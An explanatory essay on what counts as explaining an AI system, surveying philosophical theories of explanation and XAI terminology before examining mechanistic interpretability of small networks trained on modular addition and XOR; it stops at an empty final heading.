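# What counts as explaining an AI system

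## What people ask for when they ask for an explanation of an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Some of its methods replace an opaque model with one that a person can read line by line, while others keep the opaque model and add an explanation. Lawyers, regulators, philosophers and engineers nearly all agree that explainable AI matters. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter observed in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) that few of them check what the others mean by it. Their requests can differ so much that answering one does not answer another.

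The demand for explanations grew with systems that are trained rather than programmed step by step. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving more weight to some connections than to others, and passes on a number called its activation. Training changes the weights whenever the network gets an example wrong. The engineers know how each unit works and how the training ran, but they may be unable to say why the trained network answers as it does. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses this kind of opacity alongside two more familiar kinds, which arise when a company keeps its code secret or when a layperson lacks the technical knowledge to follow even a simple program. People call all three "black boxes", although publishing the code would only fix the secrecy.

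### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a trained model scored the applicant as likely to default. An engineer at the bank who asks why wants to know whether the model works as intended. The most useful answer for her might be that the model learned an accidental pattern in its training data, which she can then correct. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that an applicant who asks why is more concerned with whether the bank treated him fairly and what he could do differently next time. He could learn neither from a list of the model's weights. A regulator, who may have little interest in this applicant, wants to know whether the bank obeys equality law across thousands of applications, who tested the model, and who is responsible for its mistakes. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao 2021) adds the staff who use such a system and want to know when to trust it,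 and the firm that deploys it and wants customers and courts to accept it.

A single person's request for an explanation can contain several questions. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines a job candidate, Nora, whom a company rejects on an algorithm's recommendation. Kasirzadeh traces the rejection through a set of labelled CVs, a learning procedure, the learned function, the conversion of Nora's CV into numbers, and the output. Nora can ask "why?" about each of these. For example, she can ask whether different training data, or a different way of converting her CV into numbers, would have changed the result. According to Kasirzadeh, most technical methods address only the learned function or the features of the CV that mattered to the output.

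A "why" can also be ambiguous in another way. Philosophers widely hold that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy answered that he was full. That may explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on the plate. The loan applicant can likewise ask why the bank refused him rather than his neighbour, or why it refused him rather than offering a smaller sum, and a correct answer to one question may be useless for the other. Buijsman notes that most explanation tools don't let the person asking choose the contrast.

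### What is explained, and whether the explanation is true of it

The thing to be explained is called the *explanandum*. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) used the word for the sentence describing a phenomenon, and called the sentences that account for the phenomenon the *explanans*. In writing on AI, the explanandum is usually the phenomenon itself, which may be one output, a general ability of the system, or a pattern across many people.

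A local explanation concerns a single output or a few similar ones, and a global explanation concerns the whole system. LIME, which Fleisher describes in detail, is a widely used local method. To explain the refused loan, LIME makes many copies of the application, alters details such as salary and debt, and runs the bank's model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The size of each term in the equation shows how much salary, debt or credit history counted, at least for applicants much like this one.

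The equation may be wrong for other applicants. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate a related limit with a person identifying an insect. She thinks it is a bee when she is told that it has six legs and four wings. If someone corrects the count to three wings, she still thinks it is a bee, since it has probably lost one, but if the count drops to two, she may decide it is a fly. A single number for "how much wings matter" cannot describe her judgement.

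Explanations also differ in whether they are faithful, meaning that they match how the system actually produced its output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. If a bank tells an applicant that his income was too low, when the model's score in fact depended on something else, the explanation is plausible but misleading. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Fleisher describes a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies. LIME indicated that its output depended on snow in the background, because the training pictures of wolves happened to contain snow. This is an absurd way to recognise a wolf, but the developers needed to know that the classifier was doing it.

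Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses terms from philosophy to draw the same distinction, between a correct explanation and a good one. A complete causal account of a decision can be correct and still fail as communication because nobody can follow it. Another distinction matters for decisions about people. In a 2026 paper, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen separate the reason that moved someone to act from the reason that would justify the act. They argue that tools which explain a model after the fact are offered as showing the reason that led to the decision, but show, at most, one that could justify it.

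Checking faithfulness is harder than defining it. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, whose argument Buijsman reports, say that checking starts a regress. If a tool displays the supposed workings of a black box, something must show that the display is accurate, and then that evidence needs checking too. Buijsman thinks the regress stops early. A heat map that marks the important regions of an image correctly represents part of what the model does. It can still mislead, because a viewer who sees a highlighted shovel assumes the model recognised a shovel, when it may have responded to the colour or the outline.

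### Interpretability, explainability, transparency

People wanted machines to explain themselves before the current terms for this existed. In the 1970s MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, could answer "why" and "how" questions by displaying the hand-written rules it was applying. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), traces research on interpretable machine learning back to at least the early 1990s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence in 2016, and the abbreviation XAI spread with it. That year the computer scientist Zachary Lipton divided interpretability into transparency, meaning that a person can understand how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which explains the model's behaviour afterwards. Mittelstadt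 and colleagues adopt this division, but many others do not.

People most often use "interpretability" to describe models simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short decision tree. Fleisher remarks that people mostly treat it as something they know when they see it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, quote a definition that says the aim of interpretability is to describe a system's internals in a way that humans can understand. Zerilli (2022) applies the word to explanations rather than systems.

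"Explainability" commonly refers to post-hoc methods such as LIME, which build a second, simpler model to explain the original. Rudin objects to that usage and argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead. She also points out that an explanation in this literature means an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. For example, explaining why a bank's model gave a low score is different from explaining why people with large debts default.

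"Transparency" has at least three uses in Fleisher's survey: the opposite of opacity, a model that is interpretable by design, and code that is open to public inspection. Mittelstadt uses the word in another sense, for how people designed, tested and govern a system, and uses "interpretability" for how the system functions and behaves. The regulator in the loan example is asking mostly about transparency in Mittelstadt's sense.

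Researchers still disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. In *GFGE*, a proposal for describing explanation methods in common terms, Zhong (2026) finds three incompatible positions in the current literature. Some researchers hold that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable. Others reverse the dependence, holding that explainable models are interpretable by default but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. A third group uses the words interchangeably. Readers therefore have to check what the terms mean in each paper.

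### Four philosophical accounts of explanation

Philosophers of science argued for decades about what counts as an explanation before anyone built a deep network, and people who disagree today about how to explain AI systems draw on four of their answers.

For Hempel and Oppenheim, explaining an event means deriving it from laws. Their opening example is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury briefly drops before it climbs. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Facts about the thermometer, together with the laws of thermal expansion, entail the drop and the rise. In general, a description of the event must follow logically from the premises, which must be true, empirically testable, and include at least one general law that the derivation needs. Such an explanation could have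 predicted the event if someone had given it beforehand. But some derivations meet all these conditions without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the standard counterexamples. One can derive the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, yet the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, if men who regularly take birth control pills do not get pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, it follows that he will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

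One diagnosis is that these derivations leave out causes. On James Woodward's account, as Buijsman presents it, explanations centre on causes. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if an intervention that changes X also changes Y. The intervention must set X independently of its usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be unconnected with anything else that influences Y. An explanation of why Y has the value y gives the actual value x of X and a generalisation linking changes in X to changes in Y, both at least approximately true. The generalisation must yield y when X is x, and it must also be right about at least one case in which an intervention on X changes Y. In the loan example, X might be the applicant's debt and Y the model's decision. The account suits AI models unusually well because anyone with access can change an input and run the model again. Buijsman stresses that such an explanation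 differs from a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Tools that produce counterfactual explanations typically present one altered case, whereas Woodward requires a generalisation, and the more cases it covers, the better the explanation.

A mechanistic explanation describes how something works internally. The philosopher Carl Craver, whose account Yao summarises, describes a mechanism as parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. Activities are causes in Woodward's sense, so researchers can test a claim about a mechanism by intervening on its parts. Mechanisms also have levels, an idea related to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, and the lowest level is not always the most informative. Electrons moving in a processor make a program run, but describing their movements would be a poor way to explain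 the program. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that AI needs mechanistic explanations. They contend that much of explainable AI uses a divide-and-conquer approach and so fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which people concerned with safety need to know.

In a 1980 book, Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a question. The question fixes a topic, a set of alternatives to contrast with it, and a relevance relation, which is the kind of information that would count as an answer. Someone who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may want to know what bent it or, in a power station, what purpose its shape serves. On this view, explanation relates a theory and a fact to a context, and there is no context-free relation to discover. Van Fraassen reverses the flagpole example with a story about a tower designed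 so that its shadow would reach a certain length, where the shadow seems to explain the height. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the height is explained by the builder's wish for that shadow. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected more broadly that if nothing restricts the relevance relation, a person could pick "astral influence", and then any truth could explain any other.

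### Three framings and four questions

Out of these materials come three views of what an explanation of an AI system should be.

On the representational framing, explaining a system means describing its internal mechanisms, what its parts represent, and, on stronger versions, what it believes or aims at. The engineer comes closest to asking for this. The framing relies on the mechanistic account, and its claims are tested by interventions.

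Under the usefulness framing, an explanation is good if it lets a particular audience do something, such as predict the system, correct it, or follow its advice when the advice is right and overrule it otherwise. This framing shares van Fraassen's emphasis on the person asking but doesn't require accepting his whole theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Hempel's account already ties explanation to prediction and Woodward's ties it to control, yet both thought an explanation is correct or incorrect regardless of what its audience thinks.

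Under the socio-technical framing, the thing to be explained is the system together with the people, institutions and social conditions around it. When a loan is refused, for example, the model only produces a score. Yao cites Kieron O'Hara's observation that administrators decide how to act on an output, so an explanation of the decision has to include them. Past lending also helped cause the refusal by shaping the training data, and it lies outside the model.

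These framings can give different answers to four questions: what is being explained, to whom, what would make the explanation right, and what would show it to be wrong. For example, an explanation of the refused loan might name the applicant's debts. Under the representational framing, this explains the model's computation to anyone competent to check it. It is right if debt drives the score, and an experiment that changes the debt without changing the score would count against it. Under the usefulness framing, the audience is the applicant, and the explanation fails if he pays off his debts because of it and the bank refuses him again for the same low score. Under the socio-technical framing, what needs explaining may be a pattern of refusals in his neighbourhood. The remark about debts could then be accurate and still leave out why people there carry more debt, or why the bank chose to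 predict default. The same questions apply to a tiny network that adds numbers and to a company that refuses a customer a phone contract.

### Whether one definition can cover them all

People have drawn different conclusions from the many uses of "explanation". Fleisher concludes that the field needs a better foundation, and proposes understanding. On his definitions, a model is interpretable, or equivalently transparent, to a person if she can understand it well enough. It is explainable to her if it comes with a method whose output puts her in a position to understand why the model made its decision. She understands why something happened if she grasps an explanation of it, which consists of information about the relevant causal patterns. Grasping that information means accepting it and being able to use it, which takes more than feeling that it makes sense.

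The main argument for this proposal is that it attributes an apparent muddle to differences between audiences. Engineers, applicants and regulators all want understanding, but they need different explanations because they start with different knowledge. The definition also requires an explanation to be both true and intelligible to its audience. A bank fails an applicant if it gives him a false reason or a true one he cannot follow.

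Fleisher uses the definition to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. Critics of LIME and similar methods point out that the explaining model computes something different from the original and sometimes disagrees with it, so users are left with what Boris Babic and colleagues, in an earlier paper, called "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. He argues that many idealised scientific models misdescribe their subject and still help people understand it. Newtonian mechanics is strictly speaking false, but students learn a good deal from it about why objects fall. Mittelstadt and colleagues also make the comparison with Newtonian mechanics, but are more wary of it. An expert knows where the approximation breaks down, but lay recipients often don't, and they can find the simplified model at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading.

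A more formal attempt at a single definition comes from software engineering. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions and combined parts of them. Their version has six elements: the information given, what is being explained, the audience, a typical member of that audience, the context, and the goal of explaining. The information counts as an explanation if it helps the typical member understand what is being explained, in that context and for that goal. It only has to contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. Specifying each element prevents a different misunderstanding. Their running example is a smart coffee machine, which consumers, maintenance workers and software developers may all want explained for different purposes.

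After a case study of a traffic control system, Leue and colleagues tightened the definition to require that the information be provably correct and that its contribution to understanding be measurable. They think provable correctness is achievable for models of the system itself but problematic for models of its surroundings, which always simplify. The stricter definition appears to exclude the imperfectly faithful approximations that Fleisher defends, so the two definitions conflict over whether LIME explains anything, even though both start from understanding.

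Explanatory pluralists doubt that a common foundation would help. Yao argues that there are several kinds of explanation and that none reduces to another. A diagnostic explanation exposes a model's inner mechanisms. An explication makes an output understandable to someone. An expectation-explanation gives stable generalisations about how the model behaves, and a role-explanation justifies its use by placing it in its social setting. Yao's main argument is that explanations identify places where someone could intervene, and that different places call for different standards of success. One researcher may explain a model's classification of an image by pointing to the features that mattered, which shows how to change the output for similar images. Another may point to the mix of labels in the training data, which shows how to change the model's behaviour by training it on different data.

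Kasirzadeh draws a related conclusion from Nora's rejection. Information about features does not show her why anyone should trust the prediction, and a full answer includes the mathematical design of the algorithm and the values of the people who chose it. The methods seem to embody different ideas of what an explanation is. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, compared four closely related techniques for showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, defines an explanation as a set of contributions, one per input, that add up to the output. Another, integrated gradients, can explain an input only by comparing it with a reference input that the user must choose. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues argue that small technical changes involve large assumptions, and that a method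 that suits one field's idea of explanation may not suit another's.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks this confusion is a reason to stop asking for interpretability in general. She argues that the word and related terms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical property amounts to interpretability. People also tend to want interpretability as a means to something else, and Krishnan, as Buijsman reconstructs her case, examines whether those further aims depend on it. If the aim is justified belief in an output, a record of reliability may be enough, as some respectable theories of knowledge imply. If the aim is to prevent discrimination, auditors can examine outcomes and training data, and interpretability is then "one tool among many". If a doctor and a model disagree, it helps to know which indicators each of them tracks,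 and tests can reveal that without anyone following the model's steps. On this view, people who call the whole difficulty a "black box problem" mistake interpretability, one possible solution, for the problem itself.

Alex John London makes a similar argument from medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Buijsman replies that those doctors could still say why they chose aspirin, and that a diagnostic algorithm takes the place of the doctor's choice rather than the drug. He also objects to Krishnan that even a model with a good overall record will receive unusual inputs. Software can flag these inputs, but it cannot show which ones the model has handled sensibly and which it has got badly wrong. He suspects that whether explanations help people spot such errors is partly an empirical question. Krishnan grants that the substitutes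 might not be enough when scientists want to draw causal discoveries from a model, or when a society refuses to accept opaque systems however reliable they are.

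## A small network that adds numbers, explained by its mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability explains neural networks by their internal parts and the causal steps between them. In one of its most complete results, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks solely to add two whole numbers modulo 113, then worked out from the trained weights how the networks did it. Adding modulo 113 means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 60 + 70 = 130 becomes 17. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12.

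The main network in the study is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a single layer. It receives the two numbers and an equals sign. A table learned in training, the embedding, replaces each number with a list of 128 values. An attention step combines information about both numbers at the equals sign, and a layer of 512 neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms it. The last step gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The numbers enter as arbitrary labels, so at the start of training the network has no information that 60 comes after 59.

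Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to find out what had changed inside the network.

### Addition as rotation

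The network places the numbers on circles. In the simplest version, the 113 numbers sit in order around one circle, about 3.19 degrees apart, so 60 lies at 191.15 degrees and 70 at 223.01 degrees. The two angles add up to 414.16 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.16 degrees, the position of 17. A full turn covers all 113 numbers, so the angle left over gives the remainder when 60 + 70 is divided by 113.

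The network works with the coordinates of these points, their cosines and sines, and combines them by identities from school trigonometry. With w for the angle 2π/113:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 60 and 70, the first line gives (−0.981)(−0.731) − (−0.193)(−0.682), or 0.585. The second gives 0.811. These are the cosine and sine of 54.16 degrees. To score a candidate answer c, the network in effect turns back by the angle of c:

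cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise, but only slightly lower for a neighbouring number. If the right answer is 17, for example, 18 scores 0.998, so a small error anywhere in the network could make 18 score higher than 17.

Wrapping the numbers round the circle k times, so that w becomes 2πk/113, lowers the scores of some wrong answers but raises others. At k = 14, consecutive numbers are 44.6 degrees apart, and the score for 18 drops to 0.71. But eight such steps make almost exactly one full turn, so 25 now scores 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every frequency k places the numbers on the same 113 evenly spaced points in a different order, so some wrong answer is always right next to the correct one.

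The solution is to use several frequencies and add up the scores. Each frequency has different near misses, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each (the trained network's weights vary somewhat), the scores for 60 + 70 are:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
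|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, 33 comes closest (tied with 1), and it is still 2.4 points behind.

### The evidence that the network does this

Many procedures add correctly modulo 113, so correct answers alone are not evidence that the network uses this one. Nanda and colleagues looked for signs of it at each stage. If the embedding places numbers on circles, its values should rise and fall regularly as the numbers increase. They did, but only six frequencies were strong, and five of those mattered in later stages. The final step read almost exclusively from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those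 directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations.

These are correlations, and a network might contain such patterns without using them. The stronger tests were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace a part and measure the effect. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores sharply raised the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss, while deleting only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change the accuracy.

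The account also helped to explain grokking. Knowing which frequencies the finished network used, the researchers could measure how much it had relied on them at each point in training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circular mechanism, while its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. Then weight decay, a pressure in training towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy rose sharply. The jump came at the end of a long and fairly smooth process that didn't show in the accuracy figures. I find it hard to see how a mistaken account of the finished network would have led to this finding.

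### What the mechanistic view asks for

David Marr's three levels of analysis help to say what kind of explanation this is. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why: here, sums modulo 113. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and what procedure it follows, in this case points on circles and trigonometric identities. The implementation level concerns how something physical carries out the procedure, which for a network means multiplying matrices of weights on a chip. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is at the algorithmic level. The levels constrain each other only loosely, since, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes, many different circuits can implement one algorithm. (A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out some behaviour.)

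Researchers already know the implementation level completely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that one could write down every multiplication the network performs on 60 and 70. The list would even be a formal proof that the network outputs 17, but it would teach a reader very little. They set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic:

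- It is *model-level*: it concerns the network itself, and not the larger software system that samples from it, prompts it or gives it tools.
- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations that are merely handy for prediction, and give as an example the "efficiency" that *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* attributes to circuits.
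- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Correlations, purposes and general laws do not suffice, so a derivation that satisfied Hempel and Oppenheim could still fail here.
- It is *falsifiable*, so that some test could show it to be wrong.

The explanation of the addition network covers a general ability, getting all 12,769 sums right. It is meant for a researcher who can inspect and alter the weights. It is correct if the network goes through the stated steps, and it would have been wrong if, say, deleting frequency 14 had made no difference.

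Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of rightness explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the network's activations at each layer match the ones it predicts. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only that the outputs match. Suppose someone says that the network adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is too large. This explanation predicts every answer correctly but gets the steps wrong. After the MLP, 130 and 17 are the same point on every circle, and nobody has found a stage at which the network represents the total 130 and then subtracts 113.

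Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the addition case as an example of an explanatorily faithful explanation. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how its neurons turn one into the other. If they are right, an explanation can match the activations at every layer and still not be causal-mechanistic, because explanatory faithfulness requires only that the explanation match the states between steps, not that it describe how each step happens.

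Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the audience's existing concepts and goals. Someone who wants a guarantee of safety needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour. But they still hold that there is something in the network for the explanation to be true of.

A network might rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no explanation could get across to a human being. They conjecture that this is not a serious obstacle, and call the conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within a certain class of complexity, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and leave the class of complexity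 for others to define. The addition network supports the principle only slightly, because every piece of its method was already in textbooks, even though the method is an odd way to add.

### Choosing between explanations

Two explanations can both look valid and still conflict. This happened with networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects), a task related to modular addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, treated the trigonometric algorithm as a special case of a more general one, in which the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experimental setup exactly and came to different conclusions.

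Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from this conflict and ask which properties make an explanation more likely to be true. They collect a long list of such virtues from the philosophy of science and pick out three as the most important for choosing between rivals:

- *Simplicity* can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the field has not settled on a measure.
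- *Fruitfulness* is success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation. They distinguish it from accuracy, which is fit to the data already in hand.
- An explanation E is *hard to vary* if no small edit improves the balance between its fit and its complexity. Formally, it is at a local maximum of log P(data | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity.

The addition account does well on all three. It replaces thousands of weights with five frequencies and a few identities, it helped researchers understand training, and dropping any of the frequencies makes the account fit much worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are less satisfied with circuit explanations in general, because researchers usually explain one circuit at a time and have few laws for predicting which circuits to expect in the next network.

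### The clock and the pizza

Even similar networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A standard one learned the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed attention so that it always gave both numbers equal weight, the network learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

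Both algorithms begin with numbers as points on circles. The Clock then adds their angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Ordinary attention makes this multiplication possible. Fixed attention can only average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line is nearest to the average, that is, which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls into.

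The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For example, 60 + 70 and 93 + 37 both equal 17 modulo 113. With a single frequency, k = 1, the Clock gives 17 a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.96 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The second score is low because 93 and 37 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average falls near the centre, where all the slices meet.

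Zhong and colleagues checked for this pattern by stripping the embedding of the fixed-attention network down to one circle. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The stripped network answered 33% of the sums correctly and failed on inputs that were nearly opposite. With three circles it answered 91% correctly, while the standard network with three circles answered every sum correctly. The researchers also tested whether small changes to the first number's embedding affect the scores in the same way as small changes to the second's, which should be true of the Pizza but generally not of the Clock. The similarity was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the standard one.

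Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm side by side, or used no circles at all. Even so, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The number of frequencies varies more. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found three to eight in one-layer transformers, whereas single-layer MLPs learned every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113.

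I don't think any of this counts against the mechanistic view, though it does mean that researchers can't assume an explanation of one network carries over to a similar one. The Clock and the Pizza explain different networks, and researchers told those networks apart by looking inside them. The networks' answers alone wouldn't have been enough, since both add correctly.

### Many explanations of one network

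It is a more serious problem if a single network has many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits. For every subset of the network's parts and connections, they deleted the rest and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

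Next they worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons whose states tracked each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when an intervention changed those states. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they involve different algorithms or place the same one in different parts of the network. Larger networks also had more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

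*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how this can happen in an even smaller network. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either node can be deleted and the other will still reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because the two are equally small, but intervening on single nodes does. If A alone produced the output, switching it off in the full network would make the output go to 0. Instead, nothing changes, because B still copies the input. The same test on B gives the same result, so only the explanation that includes both nodes is consistent with both tests.

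One reply to Méloux and colleagues is therefore that their tests were too permissive, and they are sympathetic to it. They suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and anyone who leaves a part out must give a causal reason. They doubt that preferring the simpler explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one more node. They also mention a proposal to test explanations by many independent criteria.

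They also discuss, without endorsing, the reply that uniqueness does not matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different entities and make the same predictions. But if any of 45,000 incompatible explanations will do, the reason to prefer one is its usefulness, and we can no longer claim to have found *the* mechanism. This reply is much closer to the usefulness framing than to the representational one.

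Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim at. They say that a network's success on new inputs would be a miracle if its internal structure did not correspond to something real, and that an explanation's success in predicting activations layer by layer would be another miracle if the explanation were not roughly true. This gives some reason to believe that there is structure to find, but I don't see how it shows that only one description of that structure is correct. Méloux and colleagues' results also suggest that it can be unsurprising for an explanation to pass a test that looks demanding.

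### Scoring an explanation by what it lets one prove

Another way to rank explanations is by the guarantees they support. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is. This takes a lot of computation but no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works can skip most of the cases. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible, so leaving out something important weakens the guarantee. By this standard, a good explanation yields a short proof of high accuracy.

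The experiment used 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Checking all 16.8 million possible inputs proves their exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of the explanation of how they work guaranteed 95% accuracy with about four million times less computation. Proofs that used all of it were shorter still, but the best guaranteed only about 70%. The guarantee was tighter when the explanation matched a particular network's internals more closely, even among proofs of the same length.

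With this method, a wrong explanation can produce only a weak guarantee, not a false one. The method has also helped with the dispute about permutations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier accounts had missed much of the internal structure. The paper proposed an explanation that unified the two, with proofs that supported it for a large fraction of the networks studied. Many of the networks where the proofs failed turned out not to fit the explanation.

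Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the MLP in Pizza networks. Zhong and colleagues had checked what this layer does by running it on every input, which by Gross and colleagues' measure amounts to no understanding at all. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons jointly approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

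Each neuron applies ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve, and their total area is close to the score the algorithm needs. This account made it possible to bound the layer's error without trying every pair of inputs, so it could fill the gap in the explanation, at least for the Pizza algorithm.

A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a clumsy proof as much as a poor explanation. In the experiment with four numbers, a better technique for bounding sums raised one guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation. The method also doesn't identify a unique explanation, because two explanations could support equally good proofs.

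### From toy networks to large ones

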